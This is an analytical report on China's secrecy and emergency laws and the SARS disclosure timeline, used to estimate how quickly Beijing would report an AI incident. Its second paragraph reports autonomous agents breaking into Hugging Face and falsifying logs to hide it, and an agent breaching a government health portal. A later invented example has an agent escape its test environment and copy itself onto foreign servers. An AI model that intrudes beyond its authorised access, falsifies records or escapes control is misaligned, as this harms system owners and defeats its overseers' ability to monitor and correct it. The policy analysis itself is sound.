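# What SARS and COVID-19 suggest about how fast China would disclose a serious AI incident

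## The question, and who may announce an emergency in China

Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS) broke out in China in late 2002, and COVID-19 in late 2019. Both diseases spread abroad while Chinese authorities withheld part of what they knew. AI policy analysts use the two outbreaks as evidence of how soon Beijing would tell other governments if an AI system in China caused serious harm or escaped its operators' control, since there is little direct evidence on that question.

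A serious AI incident is one in which an AI system causes or nearly causes grave harm, escapes its operators' control, or enters other people's systems without permission. The recent cases listed by VOA, the US government's broadcaster, involve American AI. During a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. An agent built on a Chinese model could presumably do the same. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up an incident channel, a direct line between the two governments for such events.

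Epidemics are evidence here because the incentives look similar. A virus and a runaway program both cross borders, and people close to the event, usually in one country, learn of it first. An early warning helps other countries, which can screen travellers or patch the vulnerability the program exploits. But the government that gives the warning loses trade, exposes its officials to blame and, with AI, reveals information about its systems to a rival. It therefore has a reason to wait, and outsiders cannot easily tell that it is waiting.

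The comparison between epidemics and AI incidents is weakest on who finds out first. Hospital doctors and health officials are the first to see a new disease, whereas a company's engineers would probably be the first to notice a problem with an AI system. A foreign victim might also find evidence of an intrusion in its own logs, while no foreign health ministry can examine patients in a Chinese ward. Another difference is that epidemics are covered by the International Health Regulations (IHR), the World Health Organization's (WHO) binding rules on reporting health emergencies, while the incident channel is so far only an agreement to set up a line.

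### What counts as a state secret

Before anyone in China announces an emergency, someone has to decide that the information may be released. The statute governing that decision is the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), issued by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature. The law dates from 1988, and its current version took effect on 1 May 2024. It defines a state secret as a matter bearing on national security and interests that an authority has designated by legal procedure, and that only a limited number of people may know for a limited time. Anyone who releases one risks disciplinary punishment or, in more serious cases, prosecution.

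Article 13 allows secrecy on subjects including defence, diplomacy, economic and social development, science and technology, the investigation of crime, and anything else the national secrecy authority adds. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024), a law firm's note to clients, observes that the revision kept the original definition. CECC's *Information Control and Self-Censorship in the PRC and the Spread of SARS* (2003), a paper from the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, a US government body, had already described the list as "so broad and vague as to encompass essentially any matters of public concern". It cited a local secrecy office's website, which reported that two residents were guilty of disclosing state secrets in 1999 because they had passed on questions from a high school entrance examination.

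The law sorts secrets into three grades by how much damage a leak would do, and the grade determines which offices may classify them. The table follows the 2024 text in NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024).

| Grade | Harm from a leak | Who may classify | Usual maximum term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret (绝密) | Extremely serious | Central and provincial bodies | 30 years |
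| Highly secret (机密) | Serious | The same, and bodies of cities with districts | 20 years |
| Secret (秘密) | Harm | The same, and bodies of cities with districts | 10 years |

(Some English translations call the grades top secret, secret and confidential, so "secret" there means the middle grade.) Within each body, the official handling a matter proposes a grade, a secrecy period and a list of people who may know, and the head of the body or the head's appointee approves them. County offices can classify information only if a higher body delegates that power to them. A county office that believes it holds a secret it lacks the power to classify must first protect the information and immediately ask a superior to classify it.

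To apply Article 13, officials look the matter up in a scope list. The secrecy authority draws up these lists field by field, often with the ministry concerned; the list for health work in force when SARS appeared dated from 1996. 国家保密局's *国家秘密定密管理规定* (2025), the State Secrets Bureau's classification rules in force since 1 May 2025, implies that the lists can themselves be secret, so an outsider may have no way to check whether any list covers AI incidents.

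A new kind of incident may well not be on any list of state secrets. Article 25 of the secrecy law's implementing regulations, issued by the State Council, China's cabinet, covers this case. 云阳县信访办公室 (2024), the petitions office of Yunyang county, passed the regulations on to its staff in August 2024. An office that thinks a matter meets the legal definition of a state secret but finds no entry for it must give it a provisional secrecy grade, protect it accordingly, and refer it to the secrecy authority within 10 working days. The authority then has another 10 working days to decide. The two steps can take up to four weeks, or longer if a public holiday falls in between. Officials could clear the matter much sooner, but until they do, the office must keep it secret. An office that discovers a leak must report it within 24 hours.

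Once a superior has classified a matter, any body that summarises it, compiles from it or spells it out in detail must give the new document a matching grade, even if that body has no classifying power of its own. Documents that do not reproduce the secret content should stay unclassified. Even so, a single classified instruction on how to handle an incident could lead to many of the reports written under it being classified.

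Other rules favour disclosure. The bureau's 2025 rules forbid officials to classify anything that the public needs to know widely, anything already public, and anything that other laws require them to publish. Under the State Secrets Law, officials can be punished for classifying information they should not have, or for failing to classify information they should have, if serious consequences follow. On paper, then, an emergency that threatens the public cannot be a state secret. But the office holding the information also makes the first judgement on whether the public needs it. An official who is unsure can follow a legal procedure for waiting, but has no comparable procedure for publishing before the doubt is resolved.

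A matter stops being secret when its term expires, or when the body that classified it finds in a required annual review that secrecy is no longer needed. Under Article 20, a body that kept a matter secret while deciding and handling it can declassify it faster, by formally publishing it. The secrecy rules therefore need not delay a leadership that wants to disclose something immediately. They constrain lower offices much more. A city office that wants to publish something another body classified needs that body's consent, even after declassification, and must also put the text through a secrecy review.

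The 2024 revision also added "work secrets" to the State Secrets Law. These are matters that arise in official work and are not state secrets, but would have "certain adverse effects" if they leaked. An earlier draft had a narrower test, under which the leak would have had to obstruct the body's work or hurt national security or the public interest. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* traces the concept to the Civil Servant Law of 2005 and reads it as applying to government bodies, not to businesses or the general public. The change would matter little to an AI company's engineer, but it could matter a lot to a city official to whom the engineer reports an incident, because almost any unwelcome report would have some adverse effect if it leaked, and a serious leak of a work secret can bring disciplinary punishment.

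### Four acts and four permissions

Secrecy law governs only some of the steps between an event and a warning. Chinese law treats knowing about an emergency, reporting it to a superior, telling the public and telling foreigners as separate acts, and permission for one does not extend to the next.

If someone has classified a matter, the State Secrets Law restricts who may know about it. Access must be limited to as few people as the work allows, and to named individuals where possible. Anyone else needs approval from the head of the organization or the head's delegate. An outside specialist who could help diagnose the problem does not have access by default.

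Above all, the law encourages reporting upward. The legislature revised the general statute, the Emergency Response Law, in June 2024, and the revision took effect that November. According to NPC Observer's *Post-Covid Revisions to China's Emergency Response and Border Health Laws* (2024), local governments must report likely or actual emergencies to their superiors, using direct online or automated systems where they can. Officials may not instruct others to delay, falsify or conceal information, or stop anyone else from reporting.

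The government responsible for an emergency is also responsible for telling the public about it. This is authorised release, in which the body that the law empowers to announce an emergency publishes the information, and anyone who publishes earlier risks punishment. China Daily's *New law aims to ensure timely, accurate reporting on emergencies* (2024) stresses governments' legal duty to disclose promptly. But the government's own text undergoes an item-by-item secrecy review before publication. The revised law also requires governments to issue corrections when they find "false or incomplete information" that may affect social stability. "Incomplete" could cover almost any early warning, since the first warning of an emergency nearly always lacks some information.

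Critics and the government disagree about whether the revision left more or less room for unofficial warnings. Reuters' *China tightens disaster laws, enhances information control* (2024) described it as tightening surveillance of media reporting on emergencies. According to Asia News Network's *Revised Chinese law sparks concerns over tighter news reporting controls during emergencies*, the State Council Information Office, the government's press office, answered that critics had misunderstood and that the provisions exist "precisely to better protect journalists' legitimate interview rights". The ban on concealment protects a person who reports to a superior but, as NPC Observer describes it, gives that person no right to publish if the superior does nothing.

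An institution must carry out a review and sign a confidentiality agreement before it gives a state secret to a foreign body or to a foreign organisation's office inside China. Few city governments would attempt that in the middle of a crisis, so in practice Beijing decides whether to report an emergency to another government or an international body. Everyone involved can therefore obey the law, with the engineer telling the city and the city telling the province, without anyone outside the country hearing about the emergency.

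It is also unclear how Chinese law would classify an AI incident. The NPC Standing Committee's *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法* (2024), the Chinese text of the Emergency Response Law, covers natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and "social security" incidents. For infectious diseases, a special statute takes precedence. The law's definition of an emergency does not mention AI, so an AI incident would presumably be classified by its effects (a blackout as an accident, for example), and the officials in charge would depend on that classification.

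### Counting the days

The disclosure lag is the number of days between a stated start and a stated end. The start can be the day of the first event, the day any government body learns of it (first official knowledge) or the day the national authorities learn of it (the centre's knowledge). The end can be notice abroad, public release at home, or release of the technical details others need to respond, such as case data, samples and the virus's genome for an epidemic, or logs, methods and the model involved for an AI incident.

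Take an invented case. On 1 March an AI agent that a company is testing in a Chinese city gets out of its test environment and begins copying itself onto servers in Germany and Vietnam. The company tells the city government on 10 March, and the news reaches Beijing on 22 March. Chinese diplomats inform other governments on 25 March, state media carry an announcement on 31 March, and on 30 April the company hands its logs to foreign investigators. The same event then has nine lags, in days:

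| Start | Notice abroad (25 March) | Public release (31 March) | Technical details (30 April) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First event (1 March) | 24 | 30 | 60 |
| First official knowledge (10 March) | 15 | 21 | 51 |
| Centre's knowledge (22 March) | 3 | 9 | 39 |

A Chinese spokesman could truthfully say that Beijing gave warning within 3 days, while a server operator in Germany, who could not clean up properly without the logs, would count 60 days. Both would be right, and they could not settle whether China was quick until they agreed on which dates to use.

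The choice of start date also determines whose conduct the delay reflects. Counting from the first event includes the time before anyone noticed it, when officials may have had nothing to hide. Counting from when the central government learned of it leaves out the time the report spent with the city and province, which was 12 days in the example. For an AI incident, the date when the company's own engineers understood what had happened is also worth recording, because officials can look prompt when the company has kept quiet.

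Technical details are likely to come last. The model may be the company's most valuable property, and the bureau's 2025 rules require officials to protect pooled data that becomes sensitive at a certain scale or precision, even when no scope list mentions it. A government gives up less by saying only that something has gone wrong, though this also helps the recipient less.

An unofficial report, such as a press story or another state's discovery, may push a government to disclose an incident, but it does not end the lag. Incidents that are never disclosed have no end date and are missing from any average. Averages therefore make disclosure look faster than it is, by an amount that outsiders cannot measure.

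## SARS, November 2002 to April 2003

### The 1996 health secrecy rule

Officials who handled the first SARS cases could consult a list of what counted as a state secret in health work. The Ministry of Health and the State Secrets Bureau first issued the list in March 1990 and issued a new version on 23 January 1996, according to *Selected State Secrets Regulations on Relevant Data* (2013), a chart that the New York-based advocacy group Human Rights in China prepared for a United Nations committee. The list went well beyond epidemics. After an adjustment in November 1997, for example, it classified provincial totals of induced abortions as highly secret.

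Accounts differ on what the list required for epidemics. According to ChinaFile's *How the Chinese Spread SARS*, an essay written during the outbreak, the list classified "highest level infectious diseases" as highly secret, the middle grade. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004), the record of an American workshop, any outbreak of infectious disease was a state secret. In both accounts, secrecy ended on the day the ministry, or a body it had authorised, announced the outbreak.

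The difference matters because SARS was new, and China's 1989 law on infectious diseases did not list atypical pneumonia, as Chinese doctors called it. If the secrecy rule covered only the gravest diseases, an unexplained pneumonia probably fell outside it, and officials would have had to decide for themselves whether to classify it. If the rule covered every outbreak, SARS was secret from the first patient. Officials in Guangdong, the southern province where the disease appeared, seem to have read the rule broadly. Human Rights in China's *State Secrets* (2007) recounts that when Hong Kong officials tried to confirm reports of the disease in 2003, a Guangdong health official told them the law required infectious diseases to be state secrets.

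The rule may not have been in force. Chinese officials told the United Nations Development Programme that it had been void since 2001, though Human Rights in China could not confirm this. If the officials were right, the Guangdong official was citing a rule that had been void for about two years. That is quite possible, because the lists can themselves be classified and a provincial office may not hear of a repeal. The official's belief matters more for predicting behaviour than what the text required, because that belief kept the information from Hong Kong.

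Two other rules restricted disclosure, whether or not the information was classified. Under the 1989 infectious diseases law, provinces had a duty to publicise epidemics promptly only after the ministry authorised them. A ministry notice of November 1989 also barred individuals from giving information about epidemics to foreign media, as the legal scholar Chenglin Liu points out in *Regulating SARS in China*. Local officials could therefore break the law by publishing news of the outbreak, and they had no legal duty to report it because the law did not list atypical pneumonia.

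### Guangdong: from the first case to the first press conference

The WHO dates the first case to 16 November 2002. The patient fell ill in Foshan, near the provincial capital, Guangzhou, and infected several medical workers at a local hospital. Only hospital staff knew of the illness at that point, and they probably did not know it was a new disease. Health workers in the province became alarmed around mid-December, as cases appeared in Heyuan and Zhongshan.

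On 2 January 2003 health officials in Heyuan reported the outbreak to the provincial government, and a team of experts sent there concluded that a virus was responsible. This is the earliest firm date on which a government body knew of the outbreak. A physician in Guangzhou who was treating a patient from Heyuan alerted a local anti-epidemic station. The inference in the Institute of Medicine account is that the station told the province and the province told the ministry, because the ministry's first experts reached Guangzhou on 20 January.

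People in Heyuan were buying up antibiotics in the first days of January. On 9 January, a week after the experts had made their diagnosis, the website of a Guangzhou evening newspaper reported that the unknown virus in Heyuan was a rumour, according to CECC's *Freedom of the Press and the 2002-2003 SARS Outbreak*.

A new provincial government took office on 20 January and ordered an investigation at about the same time. A joint team from the ministry and the province went to Zhongshan, and its report reached the provincial health bureau and, presumably, the ministry in Beijing on 27 January. The report was marked "top secret", so only the most senior provincial health officials could open it, and none of them was available for three days. The bureau then sent a bulletin to hospitals across the province, but few health workers noticed it because most were on holiday for the Chinese New Year.

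The story of the unopened report comes from John Pomfret of the *Washington Post*, who relied on medical informants. ChinaFile and the Institute of Medicine both repeat his account, so they do not corroborate each other. The "top secret" marking is one grade above the level that ChinaFile gives for epidemics under the 1996 rule. Either the team classified the report higher than the rule required, or "top secret" is a loose translation of the Chinese marking.

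The three lost days probably did less harm than the restriction that followed. Because of the marking, Guangdong's health authorities could not discuss the findings with other provinces, and Hong Kong, 174 kilometres from Guangzhou, did not receive them. According to Liu, the report described the symptoms and gave hospitals several rules for handling cases, but the public did not see it until 11 February.

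Even officials cleared to read the report did not learn from it that the disease seemed highly contagious. The report also did not call for strict precautions, although medical workers had been catching the disease since November. One patient in Guangdong infected more than thirty people at a single hospital. By the end of February, health workers made up nearly half of Guangzhou's 900 cases.

The ministry informed the WHO and the provincial health bureaus of the outbreak around 7 February, according to the Institute of Medicine. Liu writes that the first official report to the WHO came from the Guangdong government on 11 February. Both could be right if the ministry sent a short notice before the province made its own report.

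On 8 February people in Guangzhou began texting each other about a "deadly flu", and that evening mentions of bird flu and anthrax appeared on local websites. On 10 February local media carried a circular that acknowledged the disease and recommended ventilation, hand-washing and vinegar fumes. Shoppers bought up the antibiotics in pharmacies, and vinegar sold out in some cities. On 11 February provincial health officials held press conferences and gave the first figures, 305 cases and five deaths.

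Provincial officials openly explained why they had waited. The head of the provincial health department said that 305 cases were not many and did not warrant an announcement, and that he was releasing the figure only because the disease had caused panic. When a reporter asked whether Hong Kong should restrict travel from Guangdong, an official replied that no such disease had been found in Hong Kong. Provincial officials admitted that they had no effective drug and had contained the outbreak only tentatively. But the Guangzhou city government announced the same day that the illness was "comprehensively" under control, and most people outside the province concluded that it was mild.

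### Hong Kong, Beijing and the March congress

On 21 February a doctor who had treated SARS patients in Guangdong travelled to Hong Kong for a wedding, already feverish and coughing. At least sixteen people at his hotel caught the disease, and they carried it to Vancouver, Toronto, Singapore and Hanoi. Hong Kong eventually had 1,755 cases and 299 deaths. A full warning from Guangdong might have prevented some of this, though not necessarily all. The doctor told staff at the Hong Kong hospital that he was highly contagious and asked them to isolate him, but they did not do so in time.

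Two days after he arrived in Hong Kong, the provincial propaganda bureau stopped Guangdong's media from reporting on SARS, because some outlets had begun to question the government's handling of it. The 1996 rule cannot explain that order, because on either reading of the rule, secrecy ended once the authorities announced the outbreak, and Guangdong had announced it on 11 February.

A woman from Shanxi province fell ill on the way home from a business trip to Guangzhou. She reached the 301 Hospital, an elite military hospital in Beijing, on 28 February according to Liu, or 2 March according to the Institute of Medicine. Her doctors in Shanxi and Beijing did not recognise the disease, and she infected at least twelve health workers and patients in two military hospitals. The ministry had told provincial health bureaus about the outbreak in Guangdong three weeks earlier, but the news had not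 reached the wards. China's Center for Disease Control did not send hospitals a nationwide bulletin on preventing the spread until 3 April.

The National People's Congress met in Beijing from 5 to 18 March to install a new government, with Hu Jintao as president and Wen Jiabao as premier. Early that month, according to the surgeon Jiang Yanyong, staff at the city's military hospitals were briefed on the dangers of SARS and ordered not to publicise it, so as not to disturb the meeting. City authorities also hid the scale of Beijing's outbreak from the Party's central leadership. As a result, although the central government had known about the outbreak in Guangdong since January, it did not know how many people were ill in Beijing.

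On 15 March the WHO issued a global warning, which Chinese media could not report. A WHO team arrived later that month at the ministry's invitation but could not enter Guangdong until 2 April. Different passages of the Institute of Medicine account imply arrival dates of 22 March and 25 March, so the wait was 11 or 8 days. The account does not identify who refused entry, but it explains why the ministry's invitation might not have been enough. Provincial governments controlled the staff and budgets of their own health bureaus, and the ministry often needed their consent to act.

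On 25 March the government acknowledged for the first time that SARS had spread beyond Guangdong. On 2 April the State Council held its first meeting on the disease and, relying on the ministry's briefing, declared it under effective control. That day the WHO advised travellers to avoid Hong Kong and Guangdong, the first such advice in its 55 years.

### Jiang Yanyong's letter and the April reversal

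The health minister, Zhang Wenkang, answered with a press conference on 3 April. He gave Beijing's total as twelve cases and three deaths and told a foreign cameraman that China was safe with or without a mask. The figures misled the WHO as well as the public, and Liu describes how it took Beijing off its list of affected areas after the press conference.

Jiang Yanyong, 72, was a former director of surgery at the 301 Hospital. A close friend had caught SARS there, and Jiang had asked colleagues how many patients they were treating. They reported 46, 40 and 60 cases at three military hospitals, a total of 146, which was about twelve times the minister's number for the whole city. On 3 or 4 April (accounts differ) he wrote to China Central Television and to Phoenix, a Hong Kong station. Neither station used the letter, but *Time* magazine obtained it and published the story on its website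 on 8 or 9 April.

Jiang accused the minister of lying, and the evidence is mixed. The army ran 16 of Beijing's 175 hospitals and withheld its SARS statistics from the ministry until mid-April, so Zhang may not have known the true total. But Jiang wrote that in March the ministry had told hospital officials that Beijing had cases and had forbidden them to make this public. The ministry therefore knew about some cases and had reason to suspect that its count was incomplete. The secrecy rule could justify refusing to give a number but not giving a wrong one.

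WHO inspectors gained access to Beijing's military hospitals on 9 April. According to ChinaFile, staff moved SARS patients out before the inspectors arrived, and some patients were driven around the city in taxis and buses during the visits. On 11 April David Heymann of the WHO told reporters that health workers were contradicting the government and that the situation in Beijing was worse than officials had admitted. The WHO put the city back on its list.

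The top leadership then changed course within days. On 13 April Premier Wen called the situation grave. On 17 April the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest decision-making body, warned officials against covering up cases, and a joint team brought the city, the ministry and the military together for the first time. The ministry formally listed SARS as a disease to be monitored and ordered every province to report each day's cases by noon the next day. On 20 April the leadership removed Zhang and Beijing's mayor, Meng Xuenong, and the government corrected its count for the capital. By 30 April the WHO was reporting 3,460 cases and 159 deaths in China.

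The reversal applied to official figures, but the authorities still controlled unofficial information. On 23 April, three days after the dismissals, the *People's Daily* reported that police in Beijing had arrested someone for sending messages about an undiagnosed contagious disease in the city. Two editors at the state news agency, Xinhua, lost their jobs that month for publishing a document about SARS. The official figures were not wholly reliable, since they tended to show fewer cases when superiors demanded fewer.

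### What stopped the information

The secrecy rule did most of its damage between early January and 11 February, mainly by keeping information from other provinces and Hong Kong. Reports went up the hierarchy, to the province by 2 January and to the ministry by 20 January, but not down to doctors on the wards. In March, an official could still have argued that the rule applied to Beijing's outbreak because it was a new occurrence that nobody had announced, but no account records anyone giving that reason. Jiang's account of the orders in his hospital mentions the congress but not the law.

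Officials also concealed epidemics before the 1996 rule existed. In January 1988, some months before China adopted the State Secrets Law, hepatitis A spread through Shanghai, and the city concealed the news until it had the outbreak under control. This protected Shanghai's economy, and Liu describes concealment as the normal way of handling floods, earthquakes and mining accidents as well. Guangdong's leaders had similar reasons to keep quiet in 2003, since news of an epidemic threatened trade and investment, and officials who reported a mishap in their jurisdiction risked being passed over for promotion. Repealing the 1996 rule would not have removed either incentive.

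Press control lasted longest, from the denials of early January, through two announcements, until the leadership allowed coverage in April. Between 10 February and 3 April only two major national news reports on SARS appeared, and both were reassuring. On 5 April nearly a quarter of Beijing residents aged 18 to 60 did not know what SARS was. The WHO ran an electronic system that searched news wires and websites for signs of outbreaks, and CECC argues that the suppression of Chinese reporting made it less effective. Censorship therefore weakened unofficial reporting, the most obvious substitute for an official notice.

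The leadership succession explains the secrecy in March better than in any other month. The order telling hospitals to keep quiet referred directly to the succession, and a new leadership had good reason to want a calm congress. But the congress closed on 18 March, and the false count came more than two weeks later. In Guangdong, a change of government in January coincided with an investigation rather than new secrecy.

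Some of the early delay came from scientific uncertainty and would have occurred in any country. Doctors did not know what caused the disease or how it spread, and Canada, with a free press, also had difficulty controlling it. On 18 February the chief virologist at China's Center for Disease Control announced, based on two samples, that the cause was chlamydia, a bacterium, when it was a coronavirus. Restrictions on samples made the uncertainty worse. Only the Center could legally hold virus samples, and scientists from other institutes who went to Guangdong for them returned without any. But none of this explains the poor disclosure of patient numbers, because a hospital can count its pneumonia cases without knowing the pathogen.

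### The lags, and what ended the silence

The table gives the delay in days from three starting points. Technical details have no single release date, so the table uses 2 April, when WHO experts could first enter Guangdong, because the government had shared little with WHO before then. The table also includes the corrected count of 20 April.

| Start | Notice to the WHO (7 or 11 February) | Public figures (11 February) | WHO experts in Guangdong (2 April) | Corrected Beijing count (20 April) |
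|---|---|---|---|---|
| First event: first case, 16 November | 83 or 87 | 87 | 137 | 155 |
| First official knowledge: Heyuan's report, 2 January | 36 or 40 | 40 | 90 | 108 |
| Centre's knowledge: ministry experts in Guangzhou, 20 January | 18 or 22 | 22 | 72 | 90 |

The figures counted from when officials knew are minimums, because officials may have known earlier. Some local health office may well have heard about the disease in December, and the ministry must have heard something before it sent experts. "Centre" here means the ministry. It is not known when the country's top leaders first learned of SARS, and they issued no explicit directive on it until 2 April.

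By a fair measure, the ministry took 18 days to tell the WHO that an outbreak existed. That figure is favourable to Beijing, but it is a poor guide to when other countries could act on good information. The government did not become faster once it knew the disease. About seven weeks passed between the first patient's arrival at the 301 Hospital and the corrected count, longer than Guangdong took to get from Heyuan's report to its first press conference.

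By the health department's own account, panic ended the silence in February. The April reversal is harder to explain because several pressures arrived together. ChinaFile attributes it to international humiliation and some pressure at home. The Institute of Medicine adds the growth of the epidemic, which by then was spreading through hospitals in Beijing, where the leaders lived. The order of events gives some indication of the cause. The WHO's travel advice of 2 April was followed by a denial the next day. The Politburo Standing Committee ordered honest reporting eight or nine days after *Time* published Jiang's figures, which a foreign inspector could check.

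Jiang's role suggests that the timing of the reversal was partly luck. A medical school classmate of his, an infectious disease specialist, later said that hundreds of people could have had more accurate information than Jiang did, but that only Jiang spoke out.

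## New WHO rules and a new Chinese reporting system after SARS

### Why SARS fell outside the old rules

When SARS appeared, China had no international duty to report it. The International Health Regulations then in force dated from 1969 and by 2003 covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. Governments had to tell the WHO within 24 hours of learning of a first case of one of these diseases. The health ministry therefore broke no WHO rule by waiting until February to report SARS.

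The old regulations also left the WHO dependent on governments. It could ask a government about rumours of an outbreak in the press, but the government had no duty to answer.

WHO member states agreed in 1995 to revise the International Health Regulations, but the work went slowly until SARS. In May 2003, a month after Beijing corrected its case count, the World Health Assembly, the member states' annual meeting, asked the director-general to take unofficial reports into account. The Assembly adopted new regulations in May 2005, and they took effect in June 2007. They bind, without ratification, every member state that does not object by a deadline.

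### What a government must report, and how soon

The 2005 regulations cover events instead of a list of diseases. An event is a "manifestation of disease or an occurrence that creates a potential for disease", and a disease is any illness that could do significant harm to humans, whatever its origin. A chemical leak or a laboratory accident can therefore qualify. An AI incident would qualify only if it caused or could cause such an illness, for example if someone used a model to make a pathogen, so an AI agent breaking into foreign servers would not be covered.

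Each country names a National IHR Focal Point, an office that the WHO can reach at any hour. China gave the job to its health ministry. Officials must use a flow chart in Annex 2 of the regulations to decide whether an event might be a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that threatens other countries through the spread of disease and may need a joint response.

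The chart removes all discretion for four diseases. A government must report even a single case of smallpox, of polio caused by the wild virus, of SARS, or of human influenza caused by a new subtype. For everything else, including illness of unknown cause, officials answer four questions:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
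4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the WHO. Otherwise it reassesses as more information comes in.

The Guangdong outbreak would have met this test in January 2003. The annex lists infections among health staff as a sign of serious impact and an unknown agent as a sign of an unusual event. Officials had evidence of both that month. They would not have needed to know that the disease could spread abroad, which they were least sure of.

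The regulations set several time limits:

| Duty | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Assess an urgent event at national level | 48 hours, as a capacity each state must build |
| Notify the WHO of an event that meets the test | 24 hours after the assessment |
| Reply to a WHO request to verify an unofficial report | 24 hours |
| Tell the WHO of evidence of a risk found in another country | 24 hours, as far as practicable |

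A government that met the first two limits would notify the WHO within three days of the news reaching the capital. If those three days had started on 20 January 2003, when the ministry's experts reached Guangzhou, China would have had to notify the WHO by 23 January, about two weeks before the ministry's actual notice.

The 24-hour deadline is weak because it runs from the assessment, and the government decides when its assessment is complete. The 48-hour figure comes from a different part of the regulations, Annex 1, which lists what a national health system should be able to do. A government that took three weeks to assess an outbreak would fall short of that standard but could still argue that it had notified the WHO on time.

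The WHO rules also set no time limit for reports to get from a hospital to the national government. Annex 1 expects local health workers to report "immediately" to the next level, and that level to pass on urgent events, but a national government can truthfully say that it notified the WHO within a day of its assessment even if a city withheld the news for a month.

After notifying the WHO, a government must keep sending it timely, accurate and sufficiently detailed information, including, where possible, case definitions, laboratory results, numbers of cases and deaths, and the conditions affecting the spread. This covers much of what other countries need to respond, but the article does not mention virus samples or genetic sequences. A separate article requires a government with evidence of an unexpected or unusual event that might be an international emergency to give the WHO "all relevant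 public health information". That phrase could be read to include a genome, but a government that wanted to withhold one could argue that it does not.

### When the WHO may act without the government

The 2005 text allows the WHO to use unofficial reports, but the WHO must first assess them and raise them with the government concerned. The government then has 24 hours to send at least a first reply, along with whatever information it has on the event. This was the largest change for a country in China's position in 2003. Under these rules, China would have had a day to answer a query about Guangdong in early February.

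If an event might be an international emergency, the WHO must offer to help the government assess it. If the government declines, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries when the risk is large enough to justify it, though it must consider the government's views.

Different rules protect information that a government has supplied itself. The WHO does not make a formal notification generally available to other states until at least one of these conditions is met: the director-general has declared an international emergency, the WHO has confirmed that the disease is spreading across borders, control measures are unlikely to work, the country lacks the means to carry them out, or the movement of travellers or goods calls for immediate measures elsewhere. The WHO must consult the government first, but the government cannot veto the release. It also cannot veto the declaration of an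 emergency, which the director-general makes after hearing a committee of experts.

These provisions give a government a modest reason to report an outbreak first, because it then has some say over how and when other countries hear about it. If it stays silent, the WHO can use press reports, and others may describe the outbreak before the government does.

But the regulations set no penalty for a government that says nothing. They provide for negotiation, mediation and, if both sides agree, arbitration. The WHO cannot fine or suspend a government for hiding an outbreak, and its inspectors cannot enter a country uninvited. In practice, the governments harmed have tended to be those that do report. After Mexico disclosed cases of a new influenza in April 2009, several countries banned pork imports, though people do not catch influenza by eating pork. China quarantined dozens of Mexican travellers,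 most of them without symptoms. The regulations discourage such measures and require states to justify them, but again set no penalty for failing to do so. Any official who watched this would have learned that reporting promptly can harm a country's trade and its travellers.

### The 2024 amendments left the assessment clock alone

Governments had a chance to close the gap after COVID-19. In January 2022 the United States proposed a broad set of changes, and states eventually submitted more than 300 amendments. A WHO (2023) compilation shows that five countries wanted a time limit on the assessment itself. Russia and Malaysia proposed 48 hours from when the focal point receives information about an event, and India, the United States and New Zealand proposed nearly the same wording.

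Member states did not adopt the limit. The amended article, as the Council of the EU reproduces it, still requires notice "within 24 hours of assessment" and sets no deadline for the assessment. The proposed limit would have helped only in part, because it would have started when the news reached the focal point in the capital, after any delay in a city or province.

The Assembly adopted a much reduced package by consensus on 1 June 2024, and it took effect on 19 September 2025. The package creates a higher alert level, the "pandemic emergency", for the most disruptive outbreaks of communicable disease. It also requires each state to name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. Much of the rest concerns poorer countries' access to medicines and finance. Negotiators rejected an "early action alert", which would have let the WHO issue recommendations on events short of an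 international emergency.

The United States and the European Union had wanted a firmer check on compliance, but the new committee of member states that will oversee implementation can only consult and assist. A government that conceals an outbreak therefore faces much the same consequences under the amended text as under the 2005 text.

Eleven states rejected the 2024 amendments: Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, Israel, Italy, the Netherlands, the Philippines and the United States. Seven of them did so because their parliaments had to approve new obligations first, and they are expected to withdraw their rejections once that happens. The objections of Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States seem to be political. The United States had started the amendment process in 2022, but the Trump administration rejected the changes as a violation of American sovereignty,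 according to The Brussels Times' *USA rejects WHO amendments to combat pandemics* (2025).

China did not reject the amended regulations, so they bind it. The earlier text still applies to the United States. Both versions set the same 24-hour limit for notification, so the rejections make little difference to how fast either government must report an outbreak. They do suggest that governments are reluctant to accept even mild outside supervision in this area, and the incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in 2026 would have to overcome the same reluctance.

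### What China changed at home

China set new reporting deadlines before the WHO changed its rules. On 9 May 2003, less than three weeks after the health minister's dismissal, the State Council issued emergency regulations on public health. A hospital that found a possible outbreak, or a group of patients with an unexplained illness, had two hours to tell the county health office. That office then had two hours to inform the county government and, at the same time, the health ministry in Beijing. The governments also had to pass the report up, with two hours from county to city, two from city to province, and one from province to the ministry. On paper, news would reach Beijing in about four hours by the first route and nine by the second. In 2003 it had taken up to 18 days, counting from Heyuan's report to the arrival of the ministry's experts.

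Under the regulations, officials who hid, delayed or falsified a report could also lose their posts and, in serious cases, face prosecution. Anyone could report a danger to the government or complain to higher authorities about local officials who had failed to act. However, as with the 2024 emergency law, these rights covered only reports to the government, so they did not allow a doctor to warn the public.

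The legislature then rewrote the infectious diseases law. The new version, in force from December 2004, made SARS a notifiable disease and allowed for outbreaks of unknown cause. It required the ministry to pass information about epidemics to the provinces, and neighbouring provinces to inform each other. Guangdong's health authorities had been unable to inform neighbouring provinces in January 2003 because their report was classified.

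The law changed the rules on public announcements less. The ministry still announces an outbreak or authorises a province to do so, and the announcement must be prompt and accurate. A province facing a new disease in 2019 therefore had to report it to higher authorities within hours, but still had to wait for Beijing before officially telling its residents.

It is unclear whether China formally repealed the 1996 health secrecy rule. Chinese officials had said that it ended in 2001, but Human Rights in China still listed it in 2013. The State Secrets Bureau was more open about a similar rule, announcing in September 2005 that death tolls from natural disasters were no longer state secrets.

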